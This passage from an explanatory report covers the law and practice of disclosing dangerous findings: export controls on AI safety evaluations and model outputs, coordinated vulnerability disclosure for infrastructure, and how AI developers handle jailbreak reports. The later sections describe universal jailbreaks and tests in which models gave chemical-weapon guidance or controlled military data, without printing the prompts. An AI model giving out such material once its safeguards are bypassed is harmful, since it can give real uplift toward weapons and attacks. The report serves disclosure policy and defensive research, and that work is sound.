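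In March 2005, before the public could read the study, the commission sent Congress an unclassified letter that disputed some of its conclusions. The letter's readers could not compare the regulator's objections with the evidence they were meant to answer. The Academies released *Safety and Security of Commercial Spent Nuclear Fuel Storage* in April, nine months after the classified version. The public version kept all the findings and recommendations, though the committee reworded some to remove protected details.

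In this case the delay probably did protect sensitive details, because the classified version analysed particular kinds of attack and the public version left those details out. The nine months were mostly spent arguing over what could be published. The committee also found that security restrictions were discouraging the regulator from sharing its analyses with the nuclear industry, and that this was slowing work on the weaknesses, which plant operators would have had to fix.

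The earlier break-even example gives a rough estimate of the harm from such delays. If an abstract report raises successful attacks from 0.1 to 0.11 a year but prompts immediate fixes that prevent a third of them, the average falls to about 0.073 a year. Delaying the report by nine months then adds 0.02 expected successful attacks, and delaying it by five years adds 0.13. If nobody makes the fixes, the delay slightly reduces expected attacks. The effect of a delay therefore depends on whether anyone who lacks the report would act on it, which officials could have tested in both cases by asking utilities.

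The spent-fuel study came out sooner partly because Congress had asked for a public summary at the start, so officials and authors argued about passages instead of the whole report. A research team can ask for the same arrangement before it accepts government money or protected data, by agreeing on who reviews the draft, how long reviewers have and whether they must identify the exact lines they object to.

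### How French law treats compiled information

France also keeps official secrets about critical infrastructure, including its list of vital operators, and punishes people who reveal them. Article 411-6 of its criminal code makes it a crime to deliver certain information to a foreign power, or to a foreign or foreign-controlled company or organisation, or to make it accessible to them. The offence covers information whose use, disclosure or *réunion* (bringing together) would harm the nation's fundamental interests. The inclusion of *réunion* goes further than the American categories and matters to anyone who derives sensitive information by combining sources. The maximum sentence is 15 years.

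The word *réunion* means that facts could qualify because of what they reveal together, even if each is harmless alone and none is classified. A ranking of French grid equipment compiled from open maps could qualify. If a researcher produced it with an AI agent running on an American company's servers, the ranking would arguably be accessible to a foreign company before the researcher had read it. Posting it online would make it accessible to everyone.

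A French prosecutor would have to show harm to fundamental interests, which is hard to prove, and would have little reason to pursue a researcher who had gone straight to the grid operator. Still, the French researcher has to predict how a court would judge the finished list, while an American one can usually just check where the information came from. The American approach is easier to follow, but it doesn't cover the most dangerous version of the list if the person who made it never asked the government for anything.

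## Export controls: when sharing a finding counts as an export

Export controls, like the French offence, depend on who receives the information. An American researcher who isn't bound by any of the protected categories may still need a government licence to describe a finding to a foreign colleague, even one in the same office. That depends on the technical content and the colleague's nationality. A good purpose, such as checking that an AI model is safe, doesn't remove the requirement.

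### The three US regimes

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover dual-use goods, software and technology. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover military items, including chemical and biological agents made for war. The Energy Department runs the third regime, known as Part 810 after its place in the federal regulations. According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, it controls technology related to producing special nuclear material. It also controls help that Americans give to nuclear programmes abroad. Part 810 covers unclassified know-how, so it applies to much reactor technology that is no longer Restricted Data.

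Each of the three covers only certain kinds of information. The EAR control "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use a listed item, and the ITAR control "technical data", the equivalent for military items. A statement that a model gave dangerous answers about chemical weapons is neither, but the answers themselves may be. Findings about software in operational technology cause fewer problems, because BIS exempts vulnerability disclosure from its controls on technology for hacking tools. The hard cases mostly involve chemicals, pathogens and nuclear technology.

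All three regimes also treat some conversations inside the United States as exports. A deemed export is the release of controlled technical information to a foreign national inside the country. Under the EAR, letting a foreign colleague read a screen or talking to them can be a release. The EAR treat the release as an export to the colleague's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. The ITAR count every country where the person has ever held citizenship, as Boston College's *Key Definitions* explains. A chemist who was born Indian and became British is British under the EAR but both Indian and British under the ITAR. US permanent residents are exempt, according to BIS's *Deemed Exports*, as are refugees and some other protected people.

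| | EAR | ITAR | Part 810 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Commerce Department | State Department | Energy Department |
| Subject | Dual-use items and technology | Military items and technical data | Nuclear technology and assistance |
| Is already published information exempt? | Yes | Yes, if it came out through a listed channel | Yes |
| Are research results meant for publication exempt? | Yes, from companies too | Only from US universities and colleges | Yes |
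| Can a private report need a licence when open publication would not? | Yes | Sometimes, but publication may need approval too | Yes |

### When caution needs a licence and publication does not

The EAR don't apply to "published" information, which is information the public can get without restrictions on passing it on. Posting it on an open website is enough, and the author doesn't need permission first. The exclusion also covers a manuscript sent to foreign co-authors, editors or reviewers, provided the author intends to make it public if it is accepted. BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* add that research intended for publication qualifies whether or not a journal ever accepts it.

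Under a note in the EAR, research results become subject to the regulations once the researchers decide to restrict them. A team that withholds its most detailed appendix because it considers it too dangerous to publish, then sends it privately to a trusted colleague abroad, may therefore need a licence if the appendix contains technology on the control list. The team could have posted the same appendix on its website without a licence.

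The rule makes more sense from the regulator's side. Controlling what everyone can already read would be pointless, while export controls are meant to cover technical documents that pass privately between countries. The drafters seem to have assumed that people withhold information to make money from it or to keep a military advantage, rather than because it is dangerous.

The EAR's separate exclusion for fundamental research is just as easy to lose. It covers science whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely, as long as they have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. Berkeley Lab's *Export Control Regulatory Agencies* warns staff that signing a non-disclosure agreement related to the research, or letting a sponsor decide which results they can publish, brings the work under export control. A team that signs FERC's agreement to see grid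 studies, or lets a utility veto its draft, takes the same risk. Berkeley Lab notes that citizenship limits have this effect too, so a team may lose the exclusion if its sponsor insists on hiring only Americans to avoid deemed-export problems.

Researchers keep the exclusion if a sponsor reviews a draft solely to protect proprietary information it supplied. Those who volunteer for US government review also keep it if they publish in line with the result. The exclusion returns once every restriction has expired or the parties have lifted it, so a team that agrees to a six-month delay does not lose it permanently.

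Part 810 produces the same odd result as the EAR, since it exempts technology that is published or prepared for publication. But an American who finds a weakness in a foreign reactor and helps the operator repair it may be giving nuclear assistance, which can need the Energy Department's authorisation even if nobody publishes anything. A general authorisation covers most such help to Britain and many other allies.

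The paradox is weaker under the ITAR, because open publication is not clearly exempt from control either. Berkeley Lab reproduces the ITAR's list of ways information can enter the "public domain", which include bookshops, public libraries and open conferences in the United States. The list also includes public release "in any form", but only after the responsible government agency has approved it. On a strict reading, a company that posted new technical data on its website without approval would be exporting it to the whole world. In 2015 the State Department proposed to state explicitly that first publication needs authorisation, but it did not adopt the wording. A court might not enforce such a requirement anyway, because US judges are hostile to prior restraints.

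The ITAR's exclusion for fundamental research is also narrower, because it covers only research at accredited institutions of higher learning in the United States. If a university chemist and a chemist at an AI company ran the same test and wrote the same paper, only the university chemist could rely on the exclusion.

Publication does not remove every risk even under the EAR, because a separate rule restricts what Americans may do anywhere in the world to support chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. That rule applies to activities rather than documents, so an author who published a working recipe knowing it would help a particular weapons programme could not rely on the exclusion for published information as a complete defence.

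### A chemical-weapons evaluation, step by step

Suppose an AI company in California wants to know whether its newest model could help someone make a chemical weapon. An American chemist leads the three-person team testing it. The other two members, one British and one Indian, are in the United States on work visas.

The British researcher writes the first set of questions from her own knowledge and sends it to the American. This is not an export, because the information is going to an American. Sending the questions back may be an export if the American has added details from the company's confidential files. Most prompts contain too little technical information to matter, since a question can be alarming without teaching the reader anything, but a long prompt that sets out part of an unpublished process may contain enough.

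Next the Indian researcher runs the questions and reads the answers. If an answer repeats a textbook, it is published information and outside the rules. If the model worked out something no source contains, the answer may be controlled, and the researcher has already seen it. The law requires permission before the release, but nobody knows whether an answer needs permission until someone has read it. If 2% of answers were controlled, a foreign researcher who read 100 of them would have an 87% chance of seeing at least one. The American could screen every answer first, but then the foreign experts would never see the ones on which the team most needs their opinion.

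The American then marks the answers and explains the errors. These corrections are accurate, new and unpublished, and discussing them with either colleague is a release even if nobody writes anything down.

Finally, the company emails its full report to government evaluators in London, which is an export in the ordinary sense. It also posts a public summary of how often the model helped and what kind of help it gave, without chemical details.

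| Transfer | Under the EAR | Under the ITAR |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from the British researcher to the American | Not an export | Not an export |
| Detailed prompts from the American to either colleague | Often no licence needed | Authorisation needed for any technical data |
| Model answers on a foreign colleague's screen | Often no licence needed | Authorisation needed for any technical data |
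| The American's corrections | Often no licence needed | Authorisation needed for any technical data |
| Full report to London | Often no licence needed | Authorisation needed for any technical data |
| Public summary without technical detail | Not controlled | Not controlled |

The controls in the EAR column are looser than one might expect because of the Australia Group, whose 43 members coordinate controls on chemical and biological exports. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, explain that certain biological technologies can go to members without a licence, and BIS treats much chemical technology the same way. Britain has long been a member and India joined in 2018, so the two colleagues are in much the same position under the EAR. A Brazilian colleague would be in a different position because Brazil is outside the group.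 An exception for foreign government agencies that work on counterproliferation may cover any part of the report to London that would otherwise need a licence.

The ITAR are much stricter. They exempt some exports to Britain, Canada and Australia, but Bloomfield and colleagues note that these exemptions exclude biological agents, and they almost certainly exclude chemical agents too. Both foreign colleagues would need the State Department's authorisation to see technical data about a military agent. Since a conversation with a model can move from an industrial chemical to a military one within a few questions, the team would have to plan for the ITAR from the start.

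### The case for a safe harbour

Bloomfield and colleagues argue that rules meant to stop the spread of biological weapons may be making such weapons more likely. Many of the best experts are foreign, and a licence to involve them can take a month or more, while competition pushes AI companies to finish an evaluation within weeks. A company can delay its product, use only American experts and get a worse evaluation, or proceed without a licence and risk heavy penalties. It might also test less.

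The article describes what the law could do to evaluators but gives no example of a company cutting an evaluation short or an agency punishing one. The timing problem may also be smaller than it looks, because both agencies can grant authorisations that last several years and cover repeated transfers to named people, so a company with a stable team could apply once. But such an authorisation has to specify the data it covers, which is awkward when the test is meant to find out what the model will output.

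Bloomfield and colleagues want the agencies to issue guidance that explains how to choose the right kind of licence, guarantees response times, and confirms that a genuine evaluation does not break the rule on Americans' activities. A US researcher who gets a model to describe steps towards a weapon might worry that this counts as helping to design one. Bloomfield and colleagues say it should not, but BIS has never confirmed this. They also want a safe harbour, an exception that would let approved organisations test with foreign specialists without a licence for each case. To qualify, an organisation might have to work only with people from low-risk countries, screen its staff, keep records for government review and submit to audits.

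They also point out that export controls give companies a reason to test their models. If a foreign user gets controlled information from a public model, its developer may be responsible for an illegal export, so a prudent developer will want to know in advance what the model can output. On balance the incentive probably favours testing, even though a company that finds a problem can no longer plead ignorance, because civil penalties can apply even to a company that did not know. Criminal liability depends on wilfulness, so a company is in the worst position if it tests, finds a problem and releases the model anyway. A safe harbour that forgave the release as well as the test would remove this incentive.

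OpenAI made a related request in a letter to the White House science office five weeks before the article appeared. Lehane (2025), the company's chief global affairs officer, asked that BIS and the State Department grant general authorisations for exports and deemed exports in AI safety work, or confirm that companies don't need them. The request covers chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and "other sensitive domains", which could include critical infrastructure. It is broader than the article's proposal and has fewer conditions. The letter mentions vetted personnel, but not audits, records or limits on nationality. OpenAI would benefit directly, and it gave no example of a test that the rules had delayed.

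Neither agency appears to have granted the request by early December 2026. BIS's largest recent rule on AI, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), published on 19 November, covers chips and foreign data centres, and its summary does not mention safety testing. Informal help may also be getting scarcer. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) describes a Commerce Department that is emphasising enforcement and engaging less with industry. The nearest thing to an exemption for foreign staff came in June, when Commerce excused some of Anthropic's employees from a licence requirement it had imposed two weeks earlier.

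### Are a model's answers exports?

The evaluation example assumed that a model's output can be controlled technology, as Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues. Both sets of regulations define controlled information by what it is useful for, regardless of who or what produced it. A detailed design for a weapon's guidance system is technical data whether an engineer or a chatbot produced it. Restricted Data is also defined without regard to its source.

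The Law Reform Institute, where two of the biosecurity article's three authors work, tested the idea. With an expert who used to classify items for the State Department, it asked models from four leading US developers about several categories of military equipment. Every model produced information that would probably count as technical data in at least one category. The testers asked plain questions and used no tricks, so a determined user could probably have got more. Because they built nothing, they could judge whether the answers were the kind of information the ITAR cover, but not whether a weapon made from them would work. They kept the categories secret to avoid giving others a roadmap.

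Public information is exempt from export controls, but a model's answer may not be, even though models learn mostly from public text. Just Security argues that a model can combine scattered facts into something that was never published, much as The Progressive's article did. An answer to one user is also not "published" merely because anyone could have asked the question. Both points are sound, but many answers will still be paraphrases of public documents, and a regulator would have to show that a particular answer was not.

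Identifying the exporter is harder. The EAR essentially define the exporter as the person in the United States who has the authority to decide on and control sending an item abroad. When someone in China asks an American model for controlled information, the user is the recipient and can hardly be the exporter too. Just Security concludes that the developer is the exporter, at least when it runs the model on its own servers, because it decides who gets access and what safeguards apply. On this view, the developer does not automatically escape civil liability when a user tricks the model.

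This argument is stronger than the similar one about Restricted Data, because civil export liability does not depend on the company's state of mind. Its weak point is that a company decides who may use its model but not what the model will output to a particular person, while the regulations were written for senders who know what they are sending. If an American user gets the answer and then emails it abroad, the user looks much more like the exporter than the company does. When an open-weight model runs on someone else's computer, the developer doesn't control who uses it or what it outputs.

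Developers also cannot easily comply, because whether an answer needs a licence depends on the user's nationality and location, which users can misstate, and on technical analysis that takes an expert hours. Blocking every answer that might be controlled would also block much of ordinary engineering. Just Security recommends technology control plans, which universities and defence companies already use, for staff who work with unreleased models, often with fewer safeguards. Under such a plan, the developer screens and trains these staff and logs what they do with the model. An evaluation team could adopt one without waiting for new guidance.

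#### The June 2026 directive

The Commerce Department went further on 12 June 2026 and treated access to a model as an export, regardless of its output. It ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and the company's own non-citizen staff, Fortune (2026) reported. According to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026), Anthropic could not verify every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

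According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the order began when a US company privately warned senior officials that researchers knew a way past the models' safeguards. The resulting rule also shut out foreign employees who might have helped to fix the weakness. On 26 June, Commerce exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and certain trusted partners from the requirement for Mythos 5. In a letter of 30 June, quoted by Cyber Security News (2026), it withdrew the requirement for both models, including for deemed exports.

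Mayer Brown doubts that the department had the authority. BIS advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands, and those opinions are still on its website. Congress was also considering a bill to let BIS regulate remote access, which would be unnecessary if BIS already had that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, but the withdrawal probably left the court with little to decide.

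The narrower claim about answers survives these objections. The three opinions protect a foreign user who runs a program without receiving any technology, but if the program's answer is itself controlled technology, the user has received some. A court could easily hold that a particular answer from a chatbot is an export even though logging in to the chatbot is not.

### The bird flu manuscript

The Dutch government has required an export licence for a scientific paper. In 2011 the virologist Ron Fouchier, of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, altered an H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. He submitted the work to Science. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, of the University of Wisconsin, had submitted a similar paper to Nature. That December a US biosecurity advisory board recommended that both journals publish the results without the details that would let others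 repeat them.

Selected scientists and health officials would have received the missing details privately. Officials found no practical way to arrange this, partly because details withheld from publication would no longer be exempt from US export law. That made it harder to choose anything between publishing in full and publishing nothing. In March 2012 the board reversed itself and supported full publication of revised versions, by 12 votes to 6 in Fouchier's case.

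The Dutch government then told Fouchier that he needed a licence to send his manuscript to Science in Washington, because EU rules controlled the export of technology relating to the virus from the EU. At a meeting in London that April, Kawaoka described his results, but Fouchier said that Dutch export law prevented him from discussing his. Fouchier first threatened to ignore the requirement, then applied under protest. The government granted the licence within weeks, and Science published the paper in June.

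Erasmus went to court over the principle, arguing that the work was basic scientific research and that its methods were already in the public domain, both of which the EU rules exempt. In September 2013 a court in Haarlem rejected both arguments. It held that the research was not basic because it had a practical aim, to find out whether the virus could become transmissible through the air. It also held that although the individual techniques were public, Fouchier's choices in combining them, and his results, were new.

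An appeal court annulled the judgment on procedural grounds in July 2015. Because Fouchier had received his licence, the court did not decide whether he had needed one. The Haarlem court's reasoning is therefore not binding, but it is still the fullest account by a European court of how export controls apply to a manuscript.

The licence delayed publication very little. Scientists worried that a government able to grant permission can also refuse it, and that few authors would know in advance whether their work was basic enough to be exempt. Defenders of the licence could argue that it is reasonable to check a manuscript describing a potentially pandemic virus before it leaves the country, but this check came too late to protect much. By April 2012, the work had been debated in public for months and many people had read the draft.

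### The EU and British exemptions

The EU's current regulation, from 2021, keeps both exemptions at issue in the Fouchier case. Information is in the public domain if it "has been made available without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Basic scientific research is work done mainly to gain new knowledge of fundamental principles and not aimed primarily at a specific practical goal. Britain kept essentially the same definitions when it left the EU.

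The tense of the European definition limits it to what is already available, whereas the EAR expressly exempt a manuscript that an author has sent to a foreign editor in the hope of publication. On the Dutch reading, an author may need a licence to send a paper to the journal, though nobody needs one to read it after publication. So the American paradox, that publishing a finding needs no licence but sharing it privately out of caution can, holds less firmly in Europe, where an author may need permission for both.

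The second exemption is also of little use to AI evaluators. Testing whether a model could help someone make a weapon has a practical aim, so by the Haarlem court's reasoning it would not be basic research. The American definition of fundamental research depends instead on whether scientists ordinarily publish such results and whether the researchers have accepted restrictions, so an evaluation with a practical aim can meet it.

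European rules are easier in one important respect, however, because neither the EU nor Britain has a general deemed export rule. If the Californian team worked in London, its members could read the model's answers and discuss the corrections in the same room without a licence, whatever their nationality, unless they knew or officials had told them that the information might go to a weapons programme abroad. Britain instead vets many foreign researchers in sensitive subjects before they arrive, under its Academic Technology Approval Scheme. The London team would run into export controls when it emailed the full report to California.

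## Coordinated disclosure: who is told first, and for how long

Researchers who may lawfully share a finding still have to choose whom to tell first. In software security they usually follow coordinated disclosure, which means telling those who can fix the flaw, then publishing after an agreed or fixed delay. The maker gets time to fix it, and the researcher can still apply pressure if the maker does nothing. This works well for a company that can send every customer an update, less well for makers of power station controllers, and even less well for AI developers.

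### The standard procedure

The researcher sends the vendor, the company that makes the product, a private report with enough detail to reproduce the flaw. The vendor acknowledges the report, confirms that the flaw is real and judges how serious it is. While the vendor's engineers write and test a fix, the two sides agree on a publication date. On that day the vendor releases the fix with an advisory, a notice that lists the affected versions and tells customers what to do. The advisory usually identifies the flaw by its number in the CVE catalogue, an international register of known flaws. The researcher often holds back the technical details for a few more weeks while customers install the fix.

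A deadline protects the public against a vendor that stalls, because the researcher may publish once it passes, even if there is no fix. The deadlines below are organisations' own policies or guidance, not law, and most organisations shorten them when attackers are already using the flaw.

| Organisation | Usual deadline |
|---|---|
| CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), at Carnegie Mellon University | 45 days after the first report |
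| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | As early as 45 days after first contacting a vendor that doesn't respond or won't set a reasonable timetable |
| Project Zero, Google's flaw-hunting team | 90 days; if the vendor meets that, details follow 30 days after the fix |
| Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers | 120 days |
| Dutch National Cyber Security Centre | 60 days for software, six months for hardware |

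Coordinators are organisations that act as intermediaries between researchers and vendors. The first, CERT/CC, was founded in 1988. CISA does this work for the US government and publishes advisories on industrial control systems. Japan has had a coordinator for many years, and EU law requires each member state to name one. A coordinator finds the right person at the vendor, tells several vendors at once when they share a flaw, and mediates when the researcher and vendor disagree about the disclosure date. It can also publish an advisory over a vendor's objection. For infrastructure, a national coordinator also knows which utilities to warn.

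### What goes wrong in infrastructure

A component maker, an equipment manufacturer and an installation contractor may all stand between the person who wrote the faulty code and the plant that runs it. In 2020 the Israeli company JSOF published 19 flaws, which it named Ripple20, in a networking component that a small American firm had been selling to other manufacturers for more than 20 years. Nobody had a full list of the products that contained it, so JSOF and several national coordinators had to trace the buyers. Some manufacturers learned only from this search that they had the component. JSOF twice postponed publication, from 90 days to more than 120, because vendors asked for more time.

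Telling everyone affected also makes a leak more likely. If each recipient of a private warning has an independent 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with 10 recipients and 63% with 100. A team that finds a flaw in widely used equipment therefore has to choose between warning most of the operators and keeping the flaw secret for long.

Operators may also have to wait for a shutdown before they can install a fix. Suppose a plant stops for maintenance every 18 months and a fix is equally likely to arrive at any point in that cycle. The chance that the next stop falls within 30 days is about 6%, and within 90 days it is 17%. Under Project Zero's rule, most plants like this one would still be running the old version when the details came out. To cover all of them, the researcher would have to wait 18 months after the fix. For equipment that will never receive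 a patch, the sensible deadline is the time operators need to put a barrier around it.

Researchers who red-team an AI model have at least one more party to tell, the model's developer. If the model helps a tester exploit a flaw in a controller, the developer can train the model to refuse, the controller's maker can repair the flaw, and the operators can isolate the device. The developer may need days, the maker months and the operators years, so a single publication date would not suit the whole study. The researchers can report the model's success as soon as the developer has responded, and withhold the details of the controller until operators have had a chance to act.

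### A long embargo: TETRA radio

TETRA is a radio standard from the 1990s that police forces, armies and infrastructure operators use in more than 100 countries. Some utilities use it both to talk and to send commands to remote equipment. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), which maintains the standard, shared the encryption methods only with manufacturers that signed a non-disclosure agreement.

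In 2021 three researchers at Midnight Blue, a small Dutch security firm, recovered the secret cryptographic methods from a radio they had bought and found five flaws. They rated two as critical, including one that left a version of the encryption sold for commercial use far weaker than its stated strength. That December they reported the flaws to the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre, which helped them reach manufacturers, governments and network operators. They published nothing for more than a year and a half, until 24 July 2023, and released the technical details that August. Midnight Blue said it had exceeded the Dutch norm of six months for hardware because the networks were sensitive, the fixes were complicated and many parties were affected.

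The researchers called the weak encryption a deliberate backdoor and argued that secrecy had kept independent experts from noticing it for decades. ETSI rejected the term "backdoor" and said that export control rules had determined the strength of the encryption. It also said that it knew of no attack on a working network, but this offers little reassurance because someone who only listens to a radio signal leaves no trace. The chairman of ETSI's TETRA committee told the journalist Kim Zetter that obscurity is one way of maintaining security.

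During the embargo, ETSI revised the standard and manufacturers prepared updates for some of the flaws. The weak encryption had no simple patch, so operators had to switch to a stronger version or add a second layer of encryption. In November 2023 ETSI agreed to make its encryption methods public, which gave the researchers much of what they wanted. In 2025 Midnight Blue reported serious flaws in a product that provided the second layer, so an operator that had followed the advice might have had to fix its encryption again.

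### No embargo: Project Basecamp

In January 2012 researchers organised by Digital Bond, an American industrial-security consultancy, presented flaws in half a dozen widely used industrial controllers at a conference in Miami, under the name Project Basecamp. They had not coordinated publication with the manufacturers. They also worked with the security company Rapid7 to release tools that let anyone test for some of the flaws or exploit them.

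Dale Peterson, who ran Digital Bond, argued that private warnings had already failed. Many of the weaknesses were design choices, such as letting controllers execute any command without checking who had sent it. Manufacturers had known about them for roughly a decade and kept selling the equipment. Peterson compared the release to Firesheep, a 2010 tool that made it so easy to hijack other people's accounts on public Wi-Fi that large websites finally adopted encryption. He wanted plant owners to see the problem for themselves and demand better products.

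The government's industrial control team, now part of CISA, had to issue alerts at short notice for flaws that had no fixes. Critics pointed out that the website owners embarrassed by Firesheep could turn on encryption within months, but a utility could not replace its controllers nearly that quickly. In their view, Peterson pressured the manufacturers by putting their customers at risk.

Some manufacturers repaired particular flaws afterwards, and the subject got more attention. But in June 2022 the security company Forescout published *OT:Icefall*, a set of 56 flaws in products from ten manufacturers, most of them again insecure by design. Forescout presented the work as a check on progress ten years after Basecamp. By that measure, Basecamp did not achieve its main aim. No publicly known attack appears to have relied on the tools, but this is weak evidence that none did, because few OT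 networks keep useful records.

| | TETRA | Project Basecamp |
|---|---|---|
| Warning before publication | More than 18 months | None coordinated with the makers |
| Reason given | Sensitive networks and slow fixes | Makers had ignored known problems for years |
| What the researchers released | Findings first, technical details weeks later | Findings and working tools together |
| Main response | Revised standard, updates, open encryption methods | Government alerts and partial fixes |

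Peterson had a good case for publishing, since manufacturers had ignored the problem for ten years, but a much weaker case for releasing the tools. The researchers could have named the products and the kind of weakness, and shown the attack on stage, without releasing the tools. The TETRA disclosure suggests that people would still have listened, because the first announcement in July 2023 made news around the world before the researchers in that case had released any technical details.

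### Why AI flaws fit badly

A jailbreak is a technique that gets an AI model past its safeguards. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, published in the magazine AI Frontiers, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that researchers often have nowhere safe to report one. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers. He says that even his organisation gets uneven treatment, and that developers listen but dispute how serious a finding is and decide alone when to act on it.

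In August 2026 the reporting routes looked like this:

| Developer | Route for a jailbreak | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bounty programme for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) outputs | Acceptance to the programme and a non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic (CBRN) | Bounty programme | Acceptance to the programme and a non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic (cyber) | Unpaid programme for Claude Fable 5 | Open to anyone; publication once both sides have agreed the timing |
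| Google DeepMind | Feedback button or legal complaint form in the product | No promise of action |
| SpaceXAI | A safety email address | None stated |
| Meta | Jailbreaks excluded from its disclosure programme | Not applicable |

Barton-Cooper wrote to the SpaceXAI address in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of harmful request. He attached redacted evidence that the model had given guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

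Because developers train their models in similar ways, a jailbreak that works on one company's model may also work on others, and a researcher who tells only one developer leaves the other affected vendors unwarned. In ordinary software a coordinator would tell them, but AI bounty agreements can restrict this. Anthropic's CBRN programme forbids participants to disclose "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones) outside of the Program without express consent", and Barton-Cooper and Gleave say it is unclear whether a participant may warn a second developer. A tester who got a model to describe a weakness in a type of chemical plant might therefore need the AI developer's permission to tell the people who run such plants.

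Defining a fix is harder still. Google has said that repairing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", which is why it doesn't want a disclosure programme for them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can usually block a jailbreak once they know of it, and that some methods block a whole class from a few examples. But their own evidence partly supports Google. In Gleave's research, combinations of simple public techniques produced tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models, so blocking one may leave an attacker plenty of others. A disclosure deadline can still work if it runs until the developer has blocked the reported technique and close variants, rather than until the model is safe.

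Developers also have reasons not to want the reports. A written warning that a model gives dangerous advice could later help someone suing the company for negligence. It could also reach the government, as happened with the warning that led to the June order against Anthropic's models. That episode seems to have improved matters for cyber jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave connect it to Anthropic's open cyber programme and to a shared scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks, which Anthropic wrote with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. They found no similar openness for chemical or biological jailbreaks, where the possible harm is at least as great.

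#### Proposals for a better system

Lee (2024), in *No Safety Without Standards*, called for a central body to receive red-teaming results and compare the uplift that different models give. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, develops the idea into three more practical proposals. The first is a standard report for AI flaws, along with rules of conduct for testers. The second is a disclosure programme at every major developer that covers a broad range of flaws and protects good-faith testers from legal action. The third is a coordination centre that would pass each report to all the companies affected.

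Barton-Cooper and Gleave want three changes now. Non-disclosure agreements should keep prompts and harmful outputs confidential, but let researchers describe their work in general terms once the problem is fixed or a set time has passed, and always let them warn governments and other developers. Companies should publish their severity scales, because outsiders can't currently see how they grade reports about their own products. Programmes should stay open all year. Later, an independent clearinghouse would take in reports, grade them, tell all affected developers at the same time and help researchers publish once the embargo ends. The developers would pay the bounties.

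The proposed agreements would separate the parts of a study much as a careful author does. The clearinghouse is a harder choice. It would give researchers somewhere to send their reports, but it would also collect working jailbreaks for every major model in one place, making it an obvious target for thieves. It could reduce that risk by deleting prompts once developers had confirmed their fixes, although open-weight models would remain vulnerable to any copy that got out. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and other universities released a first version called FLARE-AI, which sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC but depends on developers choosing to respond.

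### The legal exposure of good-faith testers

Testers who probe a model for harmful outputs usually break its terms of use, so their most immediate risk is losing their account. Lawsuits and prosecutions are less likely but more frightening. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law, prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation. In 2022 the Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the act, but that policy does not bind state prosecutors or companies that sue. The policy was also written for security flaws, and a court might not see a chatbot's dangerous advice as one.

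Copyright law forbids bypassing technical locks on protected works, and testers asked for an exemption for research on the trustworthiness of AI. The US Copyright Office recommended against it in October 2024, partly because it thought the testers' real obstacle was the companies' terms of use. Longpre and other researchers have asked developers to remove that obstacle by offering a safe harbour, a promise not to sue testers or close their accounts if they follow published rules.

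Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) examined ten bills in seven states, including four that had become law, and found neither a new offence for researchers nor a safe harbour. Disclose.io, which campaigns for legal protection of security research, still expects some indirect harm. Laws that make developers plan for catastrophic cyberattacks give them another reason to refuse any question that looks like hacking, even from someone with permission to test the system. This is an inference, and developers were already refusing such questions before the bills. Connecticut's law is the most helpful to researchers because it defines a cyberattack as access without authorisation, which excludes authorised tests.

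A safe harbour for infrastructure research should cover tests on the model and on any laboratory equipment, but not on connected plants. Owners should decide whether to allow those tests, because testing a live controller can stop a water supply. A safe harbour for chatbot research doesn't need this limit, since testing a model's answers harms nobody if the tester keeps them private.

### More flaws than people can check

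Coordinated disclosure is based on the assumption that finding flaws is slow and expensive, and AI has made that assumption false. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (October 2026) reported that the company's models had found more than 29,000 candidate flaws in important software over six months, and that people had reviewed about 6,000 of them. If both numbers cover the same period, the models produced about 4,800 candidates a month and reviewers checked about 1,000. Even if the scanning had stopped that day, reviewing the remaining 23,000 at that rate would have taken nearly two more years.

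Many of those candidates may be false alarms, so Anthropic reviews them before contacting anyone. But while a real flaw waits in the queue, the vendor does not know about it and the disclosure period has not begun. An attacker with a similar model may find the flaw in the meantime, and the queue itself is a valuable target for theft.

Some maintainers of open-source software asked for everything the models had found. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* now sends the model's reports to projects that sign up, without human review. Johnson (2026) notes in *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure* that each report includes an explanation, suggested patches and a proof of concept that demonstrates the flaw, and that some reports will be wrong. This moves the checking from Anthropic to the maintainers, who are often volunteers. Anthropic recommends the service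 only for projects that already keep up with the verified reports they receive.

Faster repair of open-source code creates a risk for OT. Industrial products contain a lot of this code, and when a project repairs a flaw in public, anyone can compare the old code with the new and find the flaw. A controller that contains the same code stays exposed until its manufacturer has adapted the fix and its owner can install it.

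#### Anthropic's programme for OT defenders

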